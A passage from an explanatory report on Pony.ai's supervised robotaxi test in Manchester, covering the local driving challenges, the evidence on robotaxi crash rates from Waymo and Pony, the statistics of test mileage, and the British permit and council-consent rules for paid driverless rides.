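Driving on the left is the most obvious difference from China. Pony's engineers can mirror much of the driving task, because a right turn across oncoming traffic in Manchester resembles a left turn in Guangzhou. But mirroring everything would cause mistakes. For example, drivers in China can usually turn right at a red light, but the equivalent left turn in Britain is not allowed without a green arrow.

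Pony has some experience of driving on the left, because it began operating in Singapore in March 2026. It still has to adapt to British roads, where speed limits are in miles per hour, traffic lights show red and amber together before green, and roundabouts are common. At a busy roundabout, the car has to predict whether an approaching driver will leave or continue round. If it waits for a perfectly clear gap, it may hold up the traffic behind it.

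Pedestrians in Britain can legally cross most roads wherever they like. Uber's engineers failed to allow for this behaviour before the fatal crash in Tempe. Since 2022 the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, has also told drivers turning into a road to give way to people waiting to cross it. Pony's software therefore has to judge whether someone standing at a corner wants to cross.

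Manchester's Metrolink trams can't swerve and take a long time to stop. A robotaxi has to recognise that the white-light signals and diamond-shaped signs for tram drivers do not apply to it. Its software also has to predict that passengers will step into the road near a stop, and keep the car from waiting where a turning tram would hit it. Trams also run through the centre of Zagreb, where Pony's cars have carried passengers since April. Pony has had practice with trams there and with driving on the left in Singapore, but its cars have to handle both together in Manchester.

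The weather in Manchester may be less of a change for Pony's cars than the city's reputation for rain suggests, because Guangzhou gets about twice as much rain in a year, much of it in heavy summer storms. Manchester's rain is more often light, and it falls through long, dark winters. Light rain is easier on the sensors than a tropical storm, but spray from lorries can dirty them for hours, and headlights reflect off wet roads. Pony has developed a system to clean the sensors, and a winter of testing would show whether it works well enough in Manchester.

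### Driving with and without detailed maps

Wayve's software, which runs Uber's supervised service in London, drives from what the sensors detect and doesn't rely on detailed maps of each street. Wayve trains a neural network to drive by learning patterns from many examples. The car still needs a route, like one from a satnav, but the software works out the lanes, signals and junctions as the car reaches them.

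A detailed map gives Pony's software information that the sensors may miss, such as a stop line hidden behind a lorry or worn lane markings in the rain. At a complicated junction, the map can record which signals are for cars and which are for trams. The car can also slow down if the sensors detect a kerb where the map shows an open lane, because something has probably changed. These advantages are greatest in a limited area that the same cars cover every day, which is how robotaxi services usually start.

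But a map takes work to make and goes out of date. Roadworks can move a lane overnight, and a company has to survey every new suburb before its cars can serve it. That could slow Pony's expansion across Greater Manchester's ten boroughs. Software that drives without such maps has to cope with unfamiliar roads anyway, so roadworks should cause it fewer problems and a new town should need less preparation. But it has to interpret the road correctly as it drives, without a stored map to correct its mistakes. Engineers can also find it harder to work out why a single large network made a particular mistake.

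Pony's and Wayve's approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. Pony says its end-to-end software reduces its reliance on maps and makes new cities cheaper to enter. Wayve still has to test its cars in each city to show that they are safe there, even if it doesn't have to survey every kerb.

So far, Pony has a stronger record than Wayve of operating without a human driver in the car. Pony sells driverless rides in four Chinese cities, while Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that Wayve's cars still have drivers on board. This doesn't settle which approach is better, because the companies also differ in their sensors, fleets and local rules. Browning reported that Uber plans to add Pony's cars to its London network alongside Wayve's. If it does, the comparison should be fairer, because both systems would face the same streets and weather.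 If the companies also published their serious takeovers in a comparable form, outsiders could judge how much the maps help.

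## What the safety record of robotaxis shows by late 2026

There is little public evidence of how safely Pony's cars drive with nobody in the driving seat. The evidence for Waymo is much better, and its driverless cars crash considerably less often than human drivers in the American cities where it operates. But Waymo uses a different system on different streets. A small test fleet in Manchester could not show how safe Pony's driverless cars are just by avoiding crashes.

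### Pony's record

On 10 August 2026 Pony announced that its vehicles had driven more than 100 million kilometres (about 62 million miles) autonomously. According to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Global Autonomous Driving Mileage Tops 100 Million Kilometers* (2026), that total combines testing with commercial operation, so it includes distance driven under a safety driver's supervision. It may also include Pony's lorries. The total alone isn't enough to calculate a crash rate for the driverless robotaxis, because it doesn't show how far they had driven with nobody in the driving seat or how many crashes they had over that distance.

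On 28 October 2021, a Pony car with no safety driver turned right in Fremont, California, then hit the road's central divider and a traffic sign. The company reported no injuries and no other vehicle involved, according to Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). On 19 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony's permit for driverless testing.

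Federal officials then looked into how Pony had reported the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes by set deadlines. Pony filed its first report 15 days after the crash and filed others later, and the agency opened a formal query. Pony found a software fault, repaired the cars and agreed in March 2022 to recall three of them, according to The Robot Report.

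Later in 2022, California also revoked Pony's permit to test with safety drivers. The state requires safety drivers to have clean driving records and had concerns about three of Pony's 71 drivers. Automotive Fleet reported that Pony confirmed the decision and said it was reviewing the notice. The decision concerned the drivers, not the software, and is relevant to Manchester because the public there currently depends on Pony and its partners choosing good safety drivers.

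In a more recent case, a passenger in Shenzhen suffered minor injuries when their hand got caught in a Pony car, Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle?* (2026) reported in October. The police watched the full video and ruled it an accident rather than a traffic collision. Pony blamed the passenger's mistake and said neither the car's safety design nor its driving was at fault.

These cases can't show how often Pony's cars crash, and there may have been others in China or Europe. Pony's Chinese permits for driverless rides are indirect evidence that its cars are safe, but they show outsiders only that officials found its accident figures acceptable. They can't be used to compare Pony's cars with human drivers in Guangzhou, let alone in Manchester.

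### Waymo's driverless miles

American law requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but not how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies in the US do not, so their crash rates cannot be known, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers.

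The institute also paid for the most useful independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded duplicates, incidents away from public roads, cases where a human was driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. That left 736 crashes across all companies.

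Most of the 736 crashes were still too minor for a fair comparison, because self-driving companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against the self-driving cars. Of the 159 remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

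Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction was probably between 60% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. But some results for single types of crash are based on very few cases. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers.

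Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more than five times the distance. They include 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 58 crashes causing death or serious injury over the same distance in the same places, whereas its cars had about three. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. The table gives Waymo's count for the main types of injury crash, whoever was at fault.

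| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

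Waymo's cars improved least on rear-end crashes, which made up about half of their injury crashes. Better software has a limited ability to prevent a crash when the driver behind fails to stop. In the institute's smaller sample, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles twice.

Insurance claims provide a check on safety that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. They had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

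For companies that keep their mileage private, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files crash reports in the US. As in Waymo's results, junction and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

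### How far to trust the comparison

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo assumes that people in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's figure is 1.49. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported and gives more weight to the busy districts where Waymo's cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are reasonable but inexact, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from city to city.

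Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 55% lower than even the institute's lower human figure. The comparison is rough because the years and cities don't match. Waymo also counts minor injuries that might never reach the police, so its real advantage is probably larger. Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers whichever benchmark is used, though the size of the advantage changes.

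The institute found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the gap. The study's injury figures support this, because minor crashes are the most likely to go unreported, and Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco were 76% less frequent than those of human drivers. However, that injury figure is based on just five crashes.

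Another objection is that average human driving is a low standard, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not alone make a service "safe". They think it is reasonable to compare robotaxis with both how well people drive and how well they could drive. Waymo replies that it measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. It also says there is too little public data for a similar comparison with taxi drivers. That comparison would be more useful in Manchester, where a robotaxi passenger would otherwise probably ride with a licensed driver.

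Waymo's cars may also have had easier roads. Both comparisons leave out motorways, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this. Waymo's weighting by district partly corrects for it. But conditions weren't easier for Waymo's cars in every way, as 41% of their crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

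The study provides little evidence about driving in rain. Only two of the 64 crashes were on wet roads, and without knowing how far Waymo's cars drove in the wet, we can't tell whether two is low. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) said the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The same would be true of Pony in Manchester, at least at first, so this limits the comparison less than the weather does.

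A driverless car can also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample, 31 were empty. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. The similar fall in crashes that set off airbags suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the improvement.

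Waymo wrote its own analysis and has an interest in the result. It responds to concerns about bias by saying that the crash reports are public, that researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations, and that its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The institute's study addresses those concerns better because its researchers sorted the crashes themselves. But they still had to use Waymo's mileage, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Independent mileage data would remove the largest remaining reason for doubt.

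These findings do not necessarily apply to Pony. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Companies with Level 4 systems can have different safety records. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a Level 4 system like Waymo's and ran driverless cars in San Francisco in the same period, but stopped in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

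Human drivers also have a lower death rate in Great Britain, with fewer than five deaths for every billion miles driven, compared with about 12 in the United States. A robotaxi with the same crash rate in both countries would therefore have a smaller safety advantage over human drivers in Britain.

### Failures that crash counts miss

Waymo's crash rate leaves out some serious problems that a robotaxi can cause without hitting anything. An unexpected stop in the road counts only if a collision follows, so a robotaxi could block a junction for an hour without affecting the rate. Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car allegedly contributed, for example by braking so sharply that two other drivers collided. It does this because police figures for human drivers also leave out such vehicles, which keeps the comparison fair.

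A stationary driverless car can delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die, and crash records would not include that death. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars had repeatedly got in the way of crews responding to emergencies. During a large power cut in the city in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets after traffic lights went out.

Crash counts can also leave out what a car does after the impact. In the Cruise case, another vehicle hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then dragged her, probably making her injuries worse. This counts as one crash in the data, although dragging her was arguably the robotaxi's worst failure. The data also depend on companies' reports, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported what happened.

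Useful extra figures for Manchester would include how often a car gets stuck, how long it stays stuck, and how often it holds up a tram or an emergency vehicle. Unlike deaths, these events are probably common enough to measure in a small fleet.

### What test miles can prove

A fleet may be lucky and drive *n* miles without a particular kind of event, such as a death, even though its true rate is above zero. If events happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. With 95% confidence, *n* miles without an event therefore rule out any rate above about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is no higher than *r* takes about 3/*r* miles without an event.

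Britain's road death rate was 4.6 per billion vehicle miles in the year to June 2025, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates*. This is the latest detailed figure, and the calculation here uses it. Final figures for 2025 are out, and TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, gives the rate as a rounded four per billion.

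The department counted 127,161 people killed or hurt in the year to June 2025, or about 370 per billion miles. The number of injury collisions is lower because one collision can hurt several people. Assuming an average of 1.3 casualties per collision, the rate would be about 285 collisions per billion miles.

The companies have not disclosed the size of the Manchester fleet, so the table is based on an assumed fleet of ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day. Together they would cover 365,000 miles a year.

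| Event | British rate per billion miles | Miles needed without one | Years for ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4.6 | 652 million | About 1,790 |
| Injury collision | About 285 (estimate) | 10.5 million | About 29 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the test cars because most collisions involve more than one vehicle, so an average car is in a collision more often than these national rates imply. Waymo puts the American average at 1.8 vehicles per crash. If the ratio is the same in Britain, the ten cars would need roughly 1,000 years for deaths and 16 years for injury collisions, both still far longer than any test will last.

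A bigger fleet would cover the required 652 million miles sooner, but it would still take years. If all 2,768 robotaxis that Pony had in September drove 100 miles a day, they would need about six and a half years, and few of those miles would be in Britain. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, less than half the distance required, and says it does not yet have enough mileage to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

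The calculation also assumes that the fleet has no injury collisions. After one, even if it was entirely another driver's fault, the fleet would need about 4.7/*r* miles instead of 3/*r*. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same too, but companies update theirs often. Waymo pools results from different software versions to get enough miles. That is sensible for judging the service as a whole, but pooled results can't rule out that the newest version is worse than the last.

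Test driving can establish much more about frequent events than about rare ones. The ten cars would cover about 30,000 miles in a month. If they never ran a red light in that time, Pony could say with 95% confidence that they do so less than once in 10,000 miles. Because test driving establishes less about rare events, a developer also needs simulation, closed-track tests and a detailed argument about how the system handles faults, and a British safety assessment could not rest on a clean record in Manchester alone.

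### Supervised miles and takeovers

Even those 1,790 years would not settle the question if a safety driver were aboard throughout. A supervised mile may be crash-free because the software drove well or because the driver stepped in to prevent a crash. The crash record reflects the software and the driver together, so it does not show how safe the cars would be without the driver.

In the institute's data on crashes serious enough to report to the police, the self-driving car struck the other party in 17 of 105 driverless cases (16%), compared with one of 41 cases where only an in-car safety driver was supervising. Safety drivers may have prevented many of the crashes that the software would have caused, leaving mostly those caused by other people. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the numbers are small and the cars came from different companies and drove in different places.

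Takeovers are the obvious way to separate the software's performance from the driver's, because a trained person takes over when they do not trust the car to continue. A steady fall in serious takeovers on the same streets would suggest the software is improving.

But cars with a low takeover rate can still be much more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose Manchester's safety drivers take over once every 5,000 miles, which is about once every seven weeks for a car driving 100 miles a day. If simulations show that one in 20 of those takeovers prevented an injury collision, the cars would have one every 100,000 miles without safety drivers. On the estimate above, British roads have one about every 3.5 million miles, so the driverless cars' rate would be about 35 times as high.

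The takeover rate alone can't show whether a car is ready to drive without supervision. Pony would also need to use simulation to estimate reliably how many takeovers prevented a crash.

Takeover counts also leave out mistakes that the safety driver missed, as in the Tempe crash. An inattentive driver takes over less often, so a company that rewarded low counts would encourage inattention.

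## What British law requires before Manchester can have paid rides

Pony, Verne and Uber need no permit for the current test, because a safety driver sits in every car. To charge for rides, they could keep the safety drivers and run the cars as licensed private hire vehicles, as Uber does in London. To remove the drivers, they would in practice need an APS (automated passenger services) permit, the national licence for self-driving taxi-like and bus-like services. The government can't grant one for a taxi-like service without the consent of every council whose area it covers, so a service across all of Greater Manchester would need the consent of ten councils.

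### Why the test needs no permit

Under the UK government's current *Code of Practice* for testing self-driving cars, a company can test any level of automation on any British road if it meets three legal conditions. A driver or operator must be ready, able and willing to take over, the car must be roadworthy, and the company must have insurance.

Trials under the code need no permits or approvals, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*, updated in May 2026. The agency, which approves new types of vehicle for British roads, gets involved in a trial only if the car breaks a rule on construction or lighting and so needs an exemption.

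The safety drivers in Manchester therefore make the test legal as well as safer. Ordinary driving law applies to them even while the software is steering. They must keep to speed limits, exchange insurance details after a collision, and not look at a screen unless it shows something relevant to the journey. The safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash was looking at her phone, which would have been an offence in Manchester even without a collision.

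The code also contains many recommendations that go beyond the law. In the 2023 edition, the government strongly recommended safety drivers with several years' experience and suggested that companies limit drivers' hours and consider having a second driver. It expected each car to record whether a person or the software was in control, and recommended logging every intervention. Companies don't have to follow this advice, but ignoring it could count against them in court after a crash. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The three conditions come from the law, so revising the code could not remove them.

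Another recommendation is that companies write a safety case, a structured argument that the trial is safe, and publish a shortened version. For Manchester, it would cover where the cars drive, how the companies train the safety drivers and what evidence they had before starting. Residents know very little about any of these.

Companies should also inform the government before a trial and talk to the police, the highway authority and the local council. A council that thinks a trial unsuitable can suggest an alternative, but it has no power under the code to forbid the trial, so the cars' presence in Manchester does not show that the city council has approved them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Transport for London (TfL) has no say over testing in the capital either.

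### The laws behind driverless rides

Parliament first dealt with who pays after a crash, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Someone hurt by a careless driver normally claims against that driver, whose insurer pays. If software was driving, the injured person might otherwise have to prove that it was defective, which would be slow and expensive. The Act makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

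This applies only to vehicles that the Transport Secretary has *listed*, meaning put on an official list. To qualify, a car must be able to drive itself safely in at least some situations, and the law must allow it to do so. Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Pony's cars in Manchester don't meet that definition, because the safety drivers have to monitor them. If one of the cars hit a cyclist during the test, the cyclist would have to rely on the ordinary law on drivers and their insurance.

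The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote in June 2026 that no vehicle was yet on the list, eight years after the Act passed.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law that May, goes much further. Once it is fully in force, three kinds of company will share responsibility for a driverless taxi:

- An *authorised self-driving entity*, probably the developer or manufacturer, will answer for how the car drives.
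- A *no-user-in-charge operator* will detect and deal with problems on journeys with nobody responsible in the driving seat.
- The *permit holder* will answer for the passenger service, including accessibility and passengers' safety from other people.

Pony would be the natural choice for the first role in Manchester and Verne for the second. Either Verne or Uber could hold the permit. The companies have not said how they would divide the roles, and a single company can hold several.

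The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. But according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), ministers were still consulting until 9 September on the safety principles that the full system needs.

On 10 June 2025 ministers decided to introduce permits before the rest of the Act, so that they could learn from small early services before finishing the wider rules. The permit scheme was also meant to address the difficulty of applying taxi, private hire and bus laws to a service with no driver, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2025). The statement set a target of spring 2026 for the first pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver.

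A public consultation that summer drew 169 responses, including 84 from individuals, 25 from local authorities and only two from trade unions, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026. He explained in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) that the government had made one change after the consultation, to let companies and officials share more information with the emergency services.

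The permit regulations and the part of the Act behind them took effect on 15 May without needing a vote, under a procedure that lets Parliament object to regulations after ministers make them. A House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the House's special attention on 19 May, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026).

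Until late 2027, a driverless taxi has to be listed under the 2018 Act, and its operator has to hold a permit under the 2024 Act.

### Two ways to sell a ride

A private hire journey normally needs three licences, one each for the driver, the car and the operator that takes the booking. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber's self-driving cars in London are licensed this way, so the law requires a human on board. The companies could do the same in Manchester if they had safety drivers with private hire licences and a council willing to license the cars. They would not need to get the cars listed or apply for a permit.

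A private hire driver, car and operator must all have licences from the same council, but the car can then carry pre-booked passengers into other areas. Many of the private hire cars working in Greater Manchester have licences from councils outside it, especially Wolverhampton.

An APS permit replaces those licences. The ordinary taxi, private hire and bus licensing rules don't apply while the permit holder runs its service in the permitted areas and vehicles.

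| | Present test | Supervised private hire | Driverless pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal driver | Safety driver | Safety driver | Nobody |
| Paying passengers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing under the 2018 Act | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Permission to carry passengers | Not needed | Three private hire licences | APS permit |
| Council's power | None to forbid it | Grants or refuses licences | Gives or refuses consent |
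| Trips into another council's area | Allowed | Allowed | Need that council's consent too |

Official sources differ on whether a company could also get an APS permit for supervised rides. The 2024 Act allows it, because the Act covers passenger services in vehicles that a company is using in a trial to develop self-driving ones. The UK government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), also includes trials with safety drivers. But on its application page, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) invites applications only for services without a safety driver.

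The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), is inconsistent about safety drivers. It excludes cars that need a safety driver from the pilot scheme, yet a later passage requires safety drivers on taxi-like services to hold a taxi or private hire licence. Officials most likely wrote that passage with the Act's wider scope in mind, while the pilots are for driverless services. A company that wanted a permit for supervised rides would have to ask DVSA whether it would accept an application.

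Pony and its partners would gain little from one anyway. They would still have to pay safety drivers with private hire licences, and they would need consent from every council in the service area. Ordinary private hire doesn't require that consent, so it is probably the easier way to start charging in Manchester. The companies also sold supervised rides first in Zagreb.

### Applying for a driverless permit

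An applicant has to satisfy two national agencies and the local councils. The VCA judges whether the car can drive itself safely, and the DVSA judges whether the company can run a passenger service. The agencies can carry out their assessments at the same time, and there is no fee during the pilot period. In early September, Popa said no one had used this route.

#### The car

The applicant needs a vehicle special order, which exempts a car from rules it can't meet. One of these rules bans leaving a vehicle unattended on the road with the engine running or the brake off, so a moving car with nobody in the driving seat would break it. The VCA issues the order on the Transport Secretary's behalf and can attach conditions. If the application succeeds, officials recommend the car for listing, and the Transport Secretary makes the final decision.

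To pass, the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, the benchmark in most research on Waymo. The VCA audits the company's working methods, examines its safety case, and checks the evidence with its own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

This would be an unusually close outside examination of Pony's technology. The VCA must decide whether an applicant's virtual testing is suitable for its purpose, so officials would have good reason to ask how well Pony's simulations represent traffic in Manchester. They would also check that remote staff only advise the car, as Pony's assistants already do.

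Approval covers only the car's operational design domain. Officials might limit approval to a list of streets or one town, or exclude snow. The company must also tell the VCA before making certain changes to the car's hardware or software. The VCA decides case by case which changes it must be told about.

Verne's own two-seater would face another obstacle. The department expects that cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get vehicle approval under current rules, because regulators have not yet adapted the rules to such designs. Converted ordinary cars will probably reach Manchester first, even if Verne finishes the two-seater soon.

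#### The company

The application to DVSA covers how the service would run and how the company would look after its passengers. It includes where the cars would park and charge, how disabled people would use them, what would happen in an emergency, and whether the company has enough money. DVSA also inspects the operation on site.

The applicant must be "of good repute", and officials may consider whether any authority, in Britain or abroad, has suspended or withdrawn its licences or permits. If Pony applied, it might have to explain why it lost its testing permits in California. If Verne applied, that loss would be less directly relevant, though the VCA would still examine Pony's driving system. Verne may be the more likely applicant because it already deals with regulators for the partnership in Europe.

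#### The councils' consent

The government encourages applicants to talk to councils before applying. These discussions have no time limit and are the councils' best chance to get changes, such as different pick-up points or fewer cars.

Once DVSA is content for an application to proceed, it asks each council for consent in writing. The council then has six weeks to answer, counting the day of the request, so a request made on Monday 1 March 2027 would need an answer by the end of Sunday 11 April. If the council does not answer in time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A council whose licensing committee meets every two months might have to call a special meeting or let an official decide to meet the deadline.

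Councils have a lot of freedom in this decision because the Act sets no criteria. The UK government's guidance suggests that they consider local transport policies, the service area and hours, and what the cars do between passengers. They don't have to assess whether the car drives safely, since that is the national agencies' job.

The Act mentions only giving or refusing consent, and the official guidance describes a council's answer as a yes or no to the application as submitted. Wong writes in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance* that councils may impose conditions, but it is safer to assume that a council has to negotiate any conditions before the formal request arrives. DVSA can attach its own conditions.

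A refusal with written reasons ends the application. The law provides no specific right of appeal, but a company can use the council's own complaints procedures, and courts can review whether a public body acted lawfully.

#### The decision and what follows

DVSA must also consult any emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. These could include National Highways, which runs England's motorways, if the cars used them. These bodies can't veto a permit, but their objections could lead DVSA to refuse it or add conditions. DVSA must also consider whether the service would help people understand how to design robotaxis for older and disabled passengers.

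Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. A company can apply to renew between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, it could apply after six months of service. By then, ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would have covered only about 180,000 miles. That is too few to measure injury rates, so DVSA would have to judge the renewal mainly on more common problems.

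The permit holder must tell the authorities about collisions, injuries, fires and dangerous near misses within 24 hours. It must also report traffic offences and any failure to reach a safe state after a fault. Officials should learn more about the service from these reports than from crash statistics alone.

It is less clear how much the public would see. The Act requires permit holders to publish reports on their services, particularly on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. When the government published its guidance in March 2026, it was still working out how to report on the pilots. If the government releases only summaries, residents may not learn details such as how often the cars block trams.

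After granting a permit, DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw it. It must notify the councils and consider their views, but it does not need their consent. The councils must consent again if the company wants to add cars, for example to go from ten in Manchester to a hundred.

### A three-mile trip through two councils

Ten councils license taxis and private hire cars in Greater Manchester: Bolton, Bury, Manchester, Oldham, Rochdale, Salford, Stockport, Tameside, Trafford and Wigan. The consent rules follow the council boundaries.

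A paid driverless ride from Piccadilly station to MediaCity would cover only about three miles, but it would start in Manchester and end in Salford. The companies would need a permit covering both areas, so both councils would have to consent.

Depending on the route, the companies might need consent from a third council. Under the Act, a service operates in an area if it carries passengers there, even if nobody gets in or out. One way to MediaCity runs along Chester Road and through part of Trafford, so the companies would need Trafford's consent to carry passengers that way. They could instead program the car to stay on the Salford side. An empty car could drive through Trafford without the council's consent.

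The government's guidance also states, "We do not expect deployments in the pilot period to be cross-boundary." The Act allows a permit to cover several councils, but the guidance suggests that the first permits will probably each cover one council's area. A pilot limited to the City of Manchester could not take the passenger to MediaCity.

A Manchester-only pilot could still be useful because it could serve the city centre, the universities and the airport. The companies already have experience of a driverless airport route in Zagreb. But passengers would find the pilot's limits hard to understand, because it could not cross the River Irwell into Salford, a short walk from the main shopping streets, or go to Manchester United's ground, which is in Trafford.

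The boundaries are a particular problem for Pony, because the links between the inner city and its suburbs were part of Manchester's appeal. A permit for the whole region would need ten consents, and a single properly explained refusal would end the application. If each council had a 90% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance of all ten agreeing would be about 35%. In practice, the councils would probably talk to one another. The companies could also find out which councils were reluctant before applying, but would then have to leave those areas out.

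Consent is simpler in London, where TfL licenses taxis and private hire cars and is the only body that has to consent to a taxi-like service. Greater Manchester could also get a single licensing body. In early 2026, ministers consulted on moving taxi licensing in England from individual councils to larger local transport authorities. Greater Manchester's would be the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, which the ten councils and the region's elected mayor run together.

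The change has probably not taken effect, since ministers were still consulting on it this year and it would need legislation. If it goes ahead, the companies may need only one consent for the region. The 2024 Act gives the power of consent to whoever issues taxi and private hire licences, so that power should pass to whichever body takes over licensing. Pony and its partners might therefore have a reason to start with private hire and wait before applying for a wider driverless service.

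### What Transport for Greater Manchester's statement means

Browning reported in October that Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM) said it had received no applications for driverless taxis. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies apply to DVSA, not TfGM. DVSA asks the taxi licensing councils for consent, and TfGM is not one of them.

Services that resemble buses need TfGM's consent. In March 2026, TfGM and TfL were the only bus franchising authorities, which decide what bus services run in their areas and have companies compete for contracts to operate them. If Pony wanted to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route with separate fares, TfGM could refuse. It has no such power over a car that someone books through Uber.

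A company could therefore have applied to DVSA without TfGM receiving anything. The councils might not have received a request either, because DVSA first decides whether an application is fit to proceed. However, a company that was serious about Manchester would probably have spoken to TfGM early, and DVSA would have good reason to seek TfGM's views. The Guardian also reported, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Begins Self-Driving Robotaxi Trial In Manchester* (2026), that no official application had been made to launch passenger services in the city. Given both reports, the companies probably had not applied by mid-October, but the reports don't cover what has happened since.

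The statement also does not rule out informal talks, which can take place long before an application. It does not mean that the test lacks a required permission. It also might not cover plans for supervised rides, because the companies would get private hire licences for those from a council.

In its statement, TfGM did not indicate whether it would welcome robotaxis. The region's published transport policy is a better guide to what local officials might ask for. Greater Manchester's transport strategy aims for half of all journeys to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport by 2040, with no overall growth in motor traffic. The region has also brought its buses under public control and is joining them with the trams in a single system called the Bee Network.

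Robotaxis could work against those aims. Every passenger who takes one instead of a tram adds a car to the road, and the cars also drive empty between bookings. The high mileage per ride in Zagreb suggests that this could be a problem, although that figure includes test driving. A pilot would produce better evidence because permit holders have to monitor their empty mileage.

They could also help, for example by taking people from a suburb with few buses to a tram stop, or home after the last tram. Pony seems aware of the local priorities, as it praised the region's "strong ambition for more connected, accessible mobility" when it announced the test. A council could use the same strategy to justify either consent or refusal, so the companies would need to show which journeys their cars would replace.

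## London's supervised rides and the argument over who decides, June to December 2026

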